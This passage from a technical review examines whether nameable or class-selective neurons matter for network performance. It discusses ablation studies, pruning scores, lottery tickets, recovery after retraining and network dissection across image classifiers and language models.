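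The negative result for CIFAR-10 could partly reflect differences between layers. Selectivity increased with depth, while silencing neurons did more damage in early layers. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and silencing them raises the loss by 5 and 6. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.9, and silencing them raises the loss by 1 and 2. Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but the rank correlation across all four is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

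Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation between class selectivity and importance for each layer separately. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no correlation in later layers. Pooling the layers can't fully explain the result, because selectivity didn't predict importance within layers either. They found much the same when they repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. They did not test selectivity for simpler features such as edges.

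That gap may matter in early layers, where neurons are more likely to respond to edges than to whole classes. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe an experiment by Ukita in which removing early-layer channels selective for edge orientation harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. An early neuron may therefore be both interpretable and important even if its class selectivity is low.

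### Removing groups of neurons, layer by layer

Amjad and colleagues removed neurons in groups, because silencing a single neuron often has a negligible effect in a network with backups. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. For most of the analysis, they recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. They then ranked neurons by mutual information and by a measure they call KL selectivity:

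*KL selectivity = max_y Σ_t P(t | y) log [P(t | y) / P(t)]*

Here *y* is a class and *t* is the neuron's state. The measure is high if the neuron behaves very differently on one class than it does overall. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on only for cats has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits and a mutual information of 0.47 bits. A neuron that is on only for five of the classes scores 1 bit on both, so the two measures rank these neurons in opposite orders.

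When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in an MNIST network together, removing those with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of the low-ranked neurons were in the first layer, where they extracted general features that the second layer needed. When the researchers ranked each layer separately in networks whose activation function turns negative totals into zero, removing the highest-ranked neurons usually did more damage than random removal, and removing the lowest-ranked usually did less. Exceptions included the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, where removing neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than random removal.

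This is moderate evidence that nameable neurons are more important than others in the same layer. But part of the correlation between selectivity and importance comes from inactive neurons. In one 250-neuron layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 neurons appeared to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. An inactive neuron has no selectivity and no importance, so a layer with many of them will show a correlation even if selectivity doesn't predict importance among the active neurons.

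The relationship was also weak in networks with batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations within each layer. This may help reconcile the two studies, because Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks. They found that it lowered the selectivity of individual channels but increased their mutual information with the class.

Neurons that look uninformative can also be essential. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off neurons and two classes, in which the class depends on whether exactly one of the neurons is on. The two neurons together determine the class, but each can be on equally often for both classes. Each neuron's selectivity and mutual information with the class are then zero, so a researcher looking for neurons that respond to one class, such as cats, would overlook both.

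### Damage to particular classes

Removing a neuron that matters for only one class may have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a neuron lowers accuracy on cats from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. With ten classes, the same drop on cats would lower it by 5 points.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of damage in networks trained on large image datasets. Removing any single channel left overall accuracy almost unchanged but significantly lowered accuracy on some classes. Removing several channels had a larger effect. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing the ten channels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that were most informative about a class lowered the probability of detecting that class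 by more than 40% on average.

These results show that a channel with no visible effect on overall accuracy can still be useful. But they don't fully support the idea that a neuron's label reveals its role. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that the class that lost accuracy in these experiments was not always the one the channel was selective for. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, which helps explain why overall accuracy barely changed.

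*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture, with some neurons mattering for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. In a network trained on MNIST, neurons with general features had the strongest effect on overall accuracy, while those with class-specific features had a smaller but still noticeable effect. Pruning by overall accuracy would therefore tend to remove class-specific neurons before general ones, much as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score gave a low rank to the unit that handled a rare exception.

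Per-class damage can't explain all of Morcos and colleagues' results. It is a good explanation for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten, so severe damage to one class should noticeably raise the overall loss unless other classes improve. Backups are a more likely explanation for those two datasets.

### Training networks for or against selectivity

Even a perfect removal experiment would leave one question open. It shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that was present throughout training, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

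*loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity*

A negative *α* penalises selectivity, and a positive *α* rewards it. They calculated the mean within each layer before averaging across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its neurons stands for a class. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
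|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding class selectivity in individual channels lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest reward reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%. These networks evidently didn't need their channels to be very selective.

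A network could avoid the penalty by spreading class information across combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of channels with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved selectivity from single channels into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. The networks probably still needed to separate the classes clearly near the output, although no single channel had to do so.

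This experiment shows that a network can learn to classify images with few class-selective channels. An ordinary network may still depend on the selective channels it has, which is what pruning tests. The penalty also targets selectivity for classes rather than nameability in general. A channel that responds to fur on many kinds of animal would have low class selectivity but a clear name.

### Selective neurons early in training

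*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks learn class-selective neurons if these neurons are largely unnecessary. The study followed ten ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs, or passes through ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four modules that make up a ResNet-50's main body. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

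In the first three modules of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random channels from the same module, but in the last module it did more. Because the comparisons were within modules, broad differences in depth can't explain the result. This is good evidence that class-selective channels are less important than average in the early and middle parts of this network but more important near the output, where the network assigns a class.

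Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the first three modules during training. A strong penalty from the start clearly lowered final accuracy, but accuracy was close to normal when the penalty began after the first epoch. They conclude that selective neurons are important for learning at the very beginning of training, and that the ones in a trained network's early and middle layers are left over from this period. They suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use class information from early layers as a crude shortcut.

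The timing result is convincing, but its cause is less certain. A strong penalty in the first epoch could disrupt training in other ways, so a different penalty of similar strength would be a useful control. Selective channels were more important early in training than later, but in the first three modules, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch.

### Pruning neurons by their labels

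Class selectivity measures only one way a neuron can be easy to name. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) instead labelled neurons with short descriptions. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, finds the images that activate a neuron most strongly and captions them with one model. A language model then summarises what the captions have in common as candidate descriptions. The method tests these by generating new images from them and checking whether the images activate the neuron.

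Bai and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 that turns aerial photographs into lists of numbers, from which a separate classifier predicts land cover such as crops or forest. They removed "uninterpretable" neurons from one layer at a time. In one test they retrained the classifier after pruning, and in the other they kept it fixed. Before pruning, the system's accuracy was 71.6%.

| Layer | Share removed | Retrained: chosen neurons removed | Retrained: random neurons removed | Fixed: chosen neurons removed | Fixed: random neurons removed |
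|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 71.1% | 69.3% | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| 4 | 59% (51% if fixed) | 72.0% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 56% (57% if fixed) | 71.8% | 71.0% | 60.5% | 56.0% |

With a retrained classifier, the system kept its accuracy after losing more than half the neurons in layers 4 and 5. But removing random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.7 points, so most of this success came from retraining and spare capacity. With a fixed classifier, removing the "uninterpretable" neurons lowered accuracy by 11 to 22 points in every layer except the third, so the original system was clearly using many of them.

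The chosen neurons were still less important than random ones in every row, by 0.8 to 2.6 points with retraining and 2.5 to 6.5 points without it. This consistency is encouraging, but Bai and colleagues mention high variance in the dataset, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

The larger problem is their definition of "uninterpretable". They removed neurons whose labels were not similar to any other neuron's label in the layer. The only neuron that detects swimming pools would therefore count as uninterpretable, while a hundred neurons with the vague label "patterned items" would not. The test compares neurons that have unusual labels with neurons that have common ones. An experimenter could test interpretability by rating how well each label predicts its neuron's activations, then comparing the damage from removing the best-labelled neurons with the damage from removing the worst-labelled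 ones.

Bai and colleagues also pruned by label in the fourth layer of a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images. Removing the neurons labelled "fishing", which made up 41.7% of the layer, left accuracy unchanged at 95.26%, so having a label didn't make a neuron important in this network. Removing the neurons labelled "pink" or "purple", which made up 29.7%, lowered accuracy to 24.3%, and accuracy on six of the ten classes fell to zero.

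The "fishing" neurons may not have been fishing detectors. Removing them left accuracy identical to two decimal places in every class, as it would if they never fired on satellite images. A neuron that never fires has no real top images, so a sorting program might return the same arbitrary images for every such neuron, and they would all get the same label. Checking their activations would settle this. The colour result also lacks a random control, so removing any 30% of the layer might have done similar damage.

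### Influential neurons that lower accuracy

A neuron can strongly influence a network and still make its answers worse. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used this idea to improve language models on multiple-choice tasks. They used integrated gradients to compute an attribution for each feed-forward neuron, scaling the neuron's weight from zero to its actual value and measuring the effect on the model's highest output score. A neuron with a high attribution supports the model's top-scoring answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

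They then removed between 5% and 40% of the highest-scoring neurons from a single layer. They tried each combination of layer and percentage and kept the one with the best accuracy on a small sample, usually the same ten questions they had used for scoring. The table shows the largest gain for each model.

| Model | Task | Original | Random pruning | High-attribution pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
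| Llama-2-7B | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 75.2% | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Positive or negative reviews (SST2) | 88.0% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reviews on a five-point scale (SST5) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 52.9% |

Ali and colleagues measured these accuracies on separate test questions, so luck with the ten selected questions can't explain the gains. The random control is harder to interpret because, for Llama-3.1-8B, random pruning left four of the six scores unchanged to two decimal places. If the control removed as many neurons as the method did, at least a few answers should probably have changed.

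Ali and colleagues argue that the removed neurons exploit patterns specific to one dataset and prevent the model from generalising. They didn't test this directly, because they chose the pruning settings separately for each task and measured accuracy on the same task. Pruning may instead have corrected the model's general tendency to prefer one answer option, such as "yes". In some layers, removing high-attribution neurons lowered accuracy, so attribution alone can't show whether a neuron is helpful.

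A rise in accuracy after pruning a neuron doesn't show that the neuron was unimportant. Anyone using pruning to test a neuron label should also check how many answers changed. If removing a neuron corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same although the neuron affected 100 answers.

### Neuron labels in language models

Selective neurons in language models often respond to a language, a grammatical role or a style. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, who ranked neurons by how useful they were to a simple classifier that predicted linguistic properties. Removing the highest-ranked neurons made tagging words by grammatical type and meaning less accurate than removing the lowest-ranked ones did. This supports the idea that interpretable neurons matter, although the damage was measured on tasks similar to those used for the ranking. However,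 Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had mixed effects.

More recent studies also warn against inferring importance from activity. *CRANE* (2026), which looks for language-specific neurons in multilingual models, notes that intervening on neurons that fire mainly for one language doesn't necessarily harm performance in that language specifically. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identifies 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguishes literary prose from AI-generated text. Removing them often improved the literary quality of the model's writing, possibly because some of them respond to literary text but steer the model away from producing it.

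The distinction between overall and specific damage also matters here. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes removing neurons selective for semantic roles, such as the agent who performs an action, then fine-tuning the model to identify roles. Removing the agent neurons lowered overall F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections, by 1.0 point in the smallest model but raised it by 5.8 points in the largest. Agents made up only 20.8% of the roles, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on other roles. The models' original scores were also below 8%, and each result came from a single run, so this is weak evidence about whether role-selective neurons are important.

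Researchers can also measure how well a label explains a neuron. In *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), a language model writes a description of a neuron, then uses it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The explanation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It doesn't measure whether the neuron matters, since a neuron with no outgoing connections could get a perfect score even though removing it would change nothing. A direct test would be to silence neurons from the same layer and check whether silencing those with higher scores does more damage.

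Such a test should use more than one replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports similar necessity scores under zero and mean ablation for neurons chosen by attribution. With one attribution method, the score was 0.49 under both. With another, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. But resampling inserts information from another input, so it may disagree with zero ablation more often than mean ablation does.

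A group of interpretable neurons may be enough to produce an answer without being the only such group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models, and finds that other sufficient groups are more common when the model is uncertain about a question than when it is confident.

### Which expectation does the evidence favour?

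In trained convolutional classifiers, the evidence suggests that class-selective neurons in early and middle layers are easier to notice but no more important for overall accuracy. The ResNet-50 experiments are the strongest support because they compare selective channels with random ones from the same module. They also show the opposite in the last module, so the conclusion doesn't extend to the whole network. In small fully connected networks without batch normalisation, selectivity does help to predict importance within a layer, though partly by separating active neurons from inactive ones.

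The evidence that nameable neurons are important is stronger when damage is measured class by class. Removing a few channels that are informative about a class can severely damage recognition of that class while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. For language models, the results are too mixed to show whether nameable neurons matter more than others. The studies use different definitions of selectivity, and few compare well-labelled neurons with poorly labelled ones from the same layer.

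## Retraining after pruning and what recovery shows

In the land-cover experiment, Bai and colleagues removed many neurons that the original system was using, yet the pruned system kept its accuracy after they retrained the classifier. Engineers usually retrain a pruned network to make it work well, so anyone who treats pruning results as evidence about neurons needs to know what kind of retraining followed.

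### Four options and the questions they answer

| Option | Remaining weights | Question about the removed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | Stay as they are | Was the trained network using them? |
| Fine-tuning | Continue training from their trained values | Can the other neurons take over? |
| Rewinding | Return to their values at or near the start of training, then train again | Could the network have learned the task without them? |
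| Training from scratch | Start again from new random values | Can any network of this smaller shape learn the task? |

Fine-tuning can completely change which neurons seem necessary. In the three-neuron network with output *y = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5h_3*, silencing any one neuron raised the loss. Suppose an engineer deletes neuron 2 and retrains the two remaining outgoing weights. Raising neuron 1's weight from 2 to 4 and lowering neuron 3's from 0.5 to −1/6 restores the original outputs exactly, 4 on input A and 3.5 on input B. Retraining also returns the loss to zero if the engineer deletes neuron 1 or neuron 3 instead. The ablation scores measured the immediate damage perfectly, but after retraining the network can do without any one of its neurons. Retraining without neuron 2 also reverses neuron 3's effect, so that it lowers the output instead of raising it.

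The choice of neurons matters again if the engineer keeps only one. After retraining, the loss is 0.03 with neuron 1 alone, 3.06 with neuron 2 alone and 4 with neuron 3 alone.

### The lottery ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a heavily pruned network could have trained well from the beginning. Their procedure removes individual weights:

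1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the smallest weights in each layer.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the pruned network, keeping the removed weights at zero.

In the iterative version, the experimenter repeats steps 2 to 4 before the final training. Removing 20% of the surviving weights each time leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds. If the pruned network matches the original network's accuracy in no more training steps than the original needed, it is called a "winning ticket".

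The control keeps the same connections but gives them new random starting weights. In a small network trained on MNIST, winning tickets matched the original accuracy until about 2.9% of the weights were left. With new starting weights, accuracy began to fall when 21.1% were left. The result therefore depended on the starting weights as well as the pattern of connections.

That advantage depends on how the network is trained. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original starting weights gave 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and new ones gave 92.07%. At the more usual rate of 0.1, both did better and were nearly equal (93.74% and 93.72%). Frankle and Carbin also found that deeper networks needed a gradual increase in the learning rate for the procedure to work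 at high rates.

Rewinding the weights to their initial values erases everything they learned, so a winning ticket is evidence about which connections can learn a task, and only indirectly about what the trained neurons were doing. Frankle and Bau rewound their image networks to a point early in training, which preserved a little of what the networks had learned.

### Random pruning recovers about as well

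When a pruned network regains its accuracy, the importance score used to choose what to remove may not be the reason. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested this by choosing channels at random. They removed the same share of channels from each pruned layer of VGG-16, working backwards from the last convolutional layer and fine-tuning for one epoch after each layer. They then fine-tuned the whole network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the ImageNet training images. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 69%.

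| Channels chosen by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Fewest zero activations | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Entropy of activations | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% | 66.4% |
| Size of gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

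Weight magnitude was the only score that beat random choice at every pruning rate, and with all the training images its lead at 50% pruning was only 0.6 points. On ResNet-50, random pruning did slightly better than magnitude in all six comparisons. For example, with half the channels removed from 16 layers, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% for random pruning and 67.7% for magnitude. Mittal and colleagues report one figure per method and don't report the spread between runs, so differences this small don't show which method is better.

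They also ranked channels by the gradient of the loss on images from just 52 ImageNet classes. After they pruned half the channels and fine-tuned on those classes, accuracy was 79.5% with this ranking and 82.0% when channels were pruned at random.

Recovery after fine-tuning doesn't validate a pruning score, because randomly pruned networks recover too. When Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy right after pruning each layer, before fine-tuning, random pruning was mostly no worse than the alternatives, although pruning by magnitude did less damage in the first four layers. Most of the scores seem to have been poor guides even to immediate damage, so the experiment doesn't clearly show fine-tuning hiding the merits of a good score.

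A longer version of the study, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), examines where the recovery happens. With half the channels removed, retraining every layer gave about 67% accuracy. Retraining only the convolutional layers gave 66.2%, retraining only the final fully connected layers gave 8%, and retraining a pruned layer and its immediate neighbours gave 57.9%. The remaining channels had to change throughout the network, which is a good reason to recheck any earlier description of a surviving channel.

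### Training the small network from scratch

Liu and colleagues went further. They kept each pruned network's architecture but replaced all its trained weights with new random ones, then trained it using at most as much computation as the original network had received.

| Network and dataset | What was removed | Unpruned | Pruned and fine-tuned | Same shape from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Channels | 93.6% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
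| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Channels | 73.3% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of channels | 70.8% | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of convolutional weights | 76.2% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

For channel pruning, pruned networks trained from scratch usually matched or beat the fine-tuned ones. The main exception to this pattern was weight pruning on ImageNet, where fine-tuning did better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the "important" weights inherited from a large network are typically not useful to the small one, and that structured pruning is useful more for the architecture it finds than for the weights it keeps.

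Other researchers dispute the claim about inherited weights. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) argues that the fine-tuned networks had a poor learning-rate schedule, and reports that with a better one, fine-tuning beats training from scratch on ResNet-34. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that fine-tuning generally did better, by a significant margin on ImageNet. When Mittal and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from scratch with half the usual number of channels, it reached 61.9%, about 5 points below the pruned and fine-tuned version. Inherited weights probably help in many settings, and how much depends on the training schedule.

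A randomly pruned network also inherits trained weights, so even a large benefit from inherited weights would not show that the pruning score identifies the channels that matter. If the engineer removes a fixed percentage of channels from every layer, the small network has the same shape whichever channels are removed, so training it from scratch can't test which ones matter.

Training pruned networks from scratch can test how a score divides the cuts between layers. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of VGG-16's channels with a method that ranks all layers together, the fourth layer kept all 128 of its channels and the eleventh kept about 48 of 512. All five runs gave a similar pattern. When trained from scratch, networks with layer widths chosen this way matched the accuracy of networks with the same percentage cut from every layer, using a fifth of the parameters. This advantage often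 disappeared on ResNets and DenseNets. LRP's advantage in the row-deletion test also seemed to come from how it divided the cuts between layers.

### A removed concept that came back

If random pruning recovers, removing neurons tied to a particular concept may not remove the concept for long. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first trained the models for three epochs to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then looked for neurons that responded to place names, scoring each neuron *i* by

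*r_i = |average activation on location words − average activation on other words|*

Lo and colleagues scored neurons that were unusually quiet on location words as highly as those that were unusually active. They then set the weights of the top-scoring half of all neurons to zero, retrained the model on the same task and repeated the search for location neurons as training went on. Many of the pruned neurons must have had other functions, so "concept neurons" is a loose label for half of a model's neurons.

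The table gives F1 for all types of name, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | DistilBERT, concept neurons removed | DistilGPT2, concept neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
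| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT found almost no names, but it regained nearly all of its performance in two epochs of retraining. In one run, F1 for location names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and then recovered to 0.941. Retrained DistilGPT2 scored higher than the original with either kind of pruning. The extra training may explain this, since the original had been trained for only three epochs. Training an unpruned model for eight more epochs would have been a useful comparison.

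In DistilBERT, the location neurons moved to earlier layers. The last layer originally held 22% of the neurons in the top half of the ranking, but only 9% after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The words that activate individual neurons are better evidence that the concept returned than these shares are, because a ranking has a top half even in a model that has lost the concept. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and by the eighth "Bronze" was back alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". A label based on the neuron's original top words would have been partly right but seriously incomplete.

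Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed", meaning that they already responded to something similar. They scored how similar each neuron's top words were before and after retraining, with a maximum of 1, and the neurons most responsive to locations tended to score above 0.5. They are rightly cautious about the link. When they repeated the experiment with names of people, the average similarity was only 0.34 in layer 3 and 0.21 in layer 4, even though both layers had become noticeably more responsive to those names.

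### Were the concept neurons special?

Removing random neurons from DistilGPT2 halved its F1, from 0.443 to 0.219. Removing the same number of concept neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. Lo and colleagues argue that this control confirms rapid recovery is specific to removing concept neurons. But if concept neurons were the most critical for finding names, removing them should have done more damage than removing random neurons, and it did much less.

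The difference in recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks. The randomly pruned model took about eight epochs to return to its level before pruning, but it had much more to regain. It gained 0.111 in the first two epochs, compared with 0.069 for the model without its concept neurons.

The control measured all types of name together, so the concept neurons could still have mattered specifically for locations, though the drop in recall roughly limits how much. Recall, the share of names the model finds, fell from 0.483 to 0.410, and locations make up about 30% of the names in the test data. Even if every lost name was a location, the model would have lost about half of the locations it used to find, assuming it originally found locations as often as other names. That would be a substantial effect specific to locations, but it would fall well short of removing the concept.

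The DistilBERT experiment had no random control, so the model's collapse may not be the stronger evidence it appears to be. The two models may have reacted so differently because they lost neurons in different layers. In DistilBERT, 12% of the concept neurons were in layer 0, which apparently turns words into vectors that every later layer depends on. In DistilGPT2, layer 0 had at most about 3% of the concept neurons, so concept pruning left it nearly intact, while random pruning would have removed about half of it. Removing as many random neurons from each layer as concept pruning did, in both models, would test this explanation.

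The control also can't show that concept pruning caused a distinctive redistribution. The share of location neurons in the last layer of the unpruned DistilGPT2 is 26% in one of the study's tables and 7% in another. The columns in one of these tables may be swapped. If so, random pruning and concept pruning led to almost the same redistribution, whichever table has the error.

The control weakens the claim that these neurons were especially important. The finding that a concept can return within a few epochs of retraining does not depend on that claim, and it matters to anyone who hopes to remove an unwanted ability by pruning.

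### Task-specific models and a score that beats chance

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* reports a clearer success for a score. It covers four Qwen2.5 models, two trained for mathematics and two for writing code, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The experimenters recorded each feed-forward neuron's average absolute activation on 800 prompts from the model's own task (the target) and on prompts from two other tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. They scored each neuron by

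*S = (μ_target − μ_other) / (σ + ε)*

where *σ* is the standard deviation over all the prompts and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then deleted the lowest-scoring 5% to 35% of neurons in every layer and fine-tuned the models for two epochs with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

| Model | Original | 20% removed | 20%, fine-tuned | 35% removed | 35%, fine-tuned |
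|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7B | 85.4% | 65.9% | 78.0% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8% | 32.9% | 44.5% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Before fine-tuning, all four models were more accurate after deleting the selected neurons than after deleting random ones, at every pruning level. The random control used only two seeds, which is few given how much random deletions varied in the row-deletion tests, but the consistency across models makes the result more credible. Every layer lost the same share of neurons, so the advantage should come from which neurons were deleted within each layer.

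Deleting the highest-scoring neurons instead brought the models close to failure at 5% and to complete collapse at about 10%, while their answers on the other two tasks stayed relatively close to the original model's. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons had the opposite effect, with the largest changes on the other tasks. This is good evidence that the score separates neurons by task, because general damage would have affected both kinds of task.

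At 35%, fine-tuning restored between 43% and 59% of the lost accuracy. But the study reports fine-tuning results only for models pruned by this score, not for randomly pruned ones. It therefore shows that the score predicts immediate damage, but not whether a randomly pruned model would have reached the same accuracy after the same fine-tuning, as the image classifiers did, or whether a model could relearn mathematics after losing the neurons most associated with it.

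Some of the recovery probably came from fixing the models' output rather than their reasoning. With 35% pruned, the small code model got stuck in repetitive loops or failed to stop on 92% of prompts, and fine-tuning cut this to 1.5%. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 30% of the model pruned, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. Retraining on general instructions helped slightly more than retraining on mathematics problems, even for mathematics. A model that regains accuracy may have relearned how to present answers it could already work out, in which case other neurons didn't need to take over from the pruned ones.

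### Immediate damage and replaceability

The results from the image classifiers and the task-specific models are compatible because a score computed on the trained network can identify the neurons that the network is using, but not whether the network can replace them. Replacement depends on what the remaining neurons can learn, how many there are and how long retraining lasts, none of which the score measures.

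Experiments on language models provide some direct evidence that retraining narrows the gap between pruning scores. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned weights and then trained the remaining weights of one block at a time to reproduce the original model's activations. After Wanda removed half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B, this retraining lowered perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68 in 1.4 hours. With retraining, magnitude pruning's disadvantage against more elaborate scores shrank as models got larger, in tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters. The result may not carry over fully to neuron pruning, because the simple baseline was magnitude rather than random choice and the main experiments removed weights rather than neurons.

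To test whether a score identifies neurons that are hard to replace, an experimenter needs to remove the highest-scoring neurons from one copy of the network and random neurons from the same layers of another, then give both copies the same retraining. If the accuracy gap between the copies closes, the network was using the high-scoring neurons but could replace them. If the gap persists, those neurons may be hard to replace, although longer retraining could still close it. The experimenter needs to repeat the comparison with several random sets of neurons, and accuracy at several points during retraining is more informative than the final accuracy alone.

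Pruning can also change the importance ranking before any retraining begins. Salim and colleagues recomputed the importance of the remaining attention heads and feed-forward neurons after pruning, and compared their order with that in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% removed, but only 0.69 to 0.77 with 50% removed. The most and least important of those remaining mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle shifted the most.

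## Checking neuron labels in the compressed model

Compression can change what a neuron responds to as well as how much it matters. Salim and colleagues compared importance rankings before and after pruning. A researcher can compare labels in the same way, by labelling each neuron in the original model and again in the compressed model, then counting how many labels stay the same. The count depends on the labelling method's criterion for matching a neuron to a concept.

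### How network dissection labels a neuron

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the places in an image where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled. It uses Broden, a collection of images with pixel-level labels for colours, textures, objects, scenes and other concepts. Frankle and Bau used it as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
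2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how far the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that people labelled with that concept.

The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either:

*IoU(k, c) = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|*

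*M_k* is the set of pixels marked for channel *k*, and *L_c* is the set labelled with concept *c*. IoU, or "intersection over union", is also called Jaccard overlap. A channel counts as interpretable if its IoU with some concept is above 0.05, and its label is the concept with the highest IoU.

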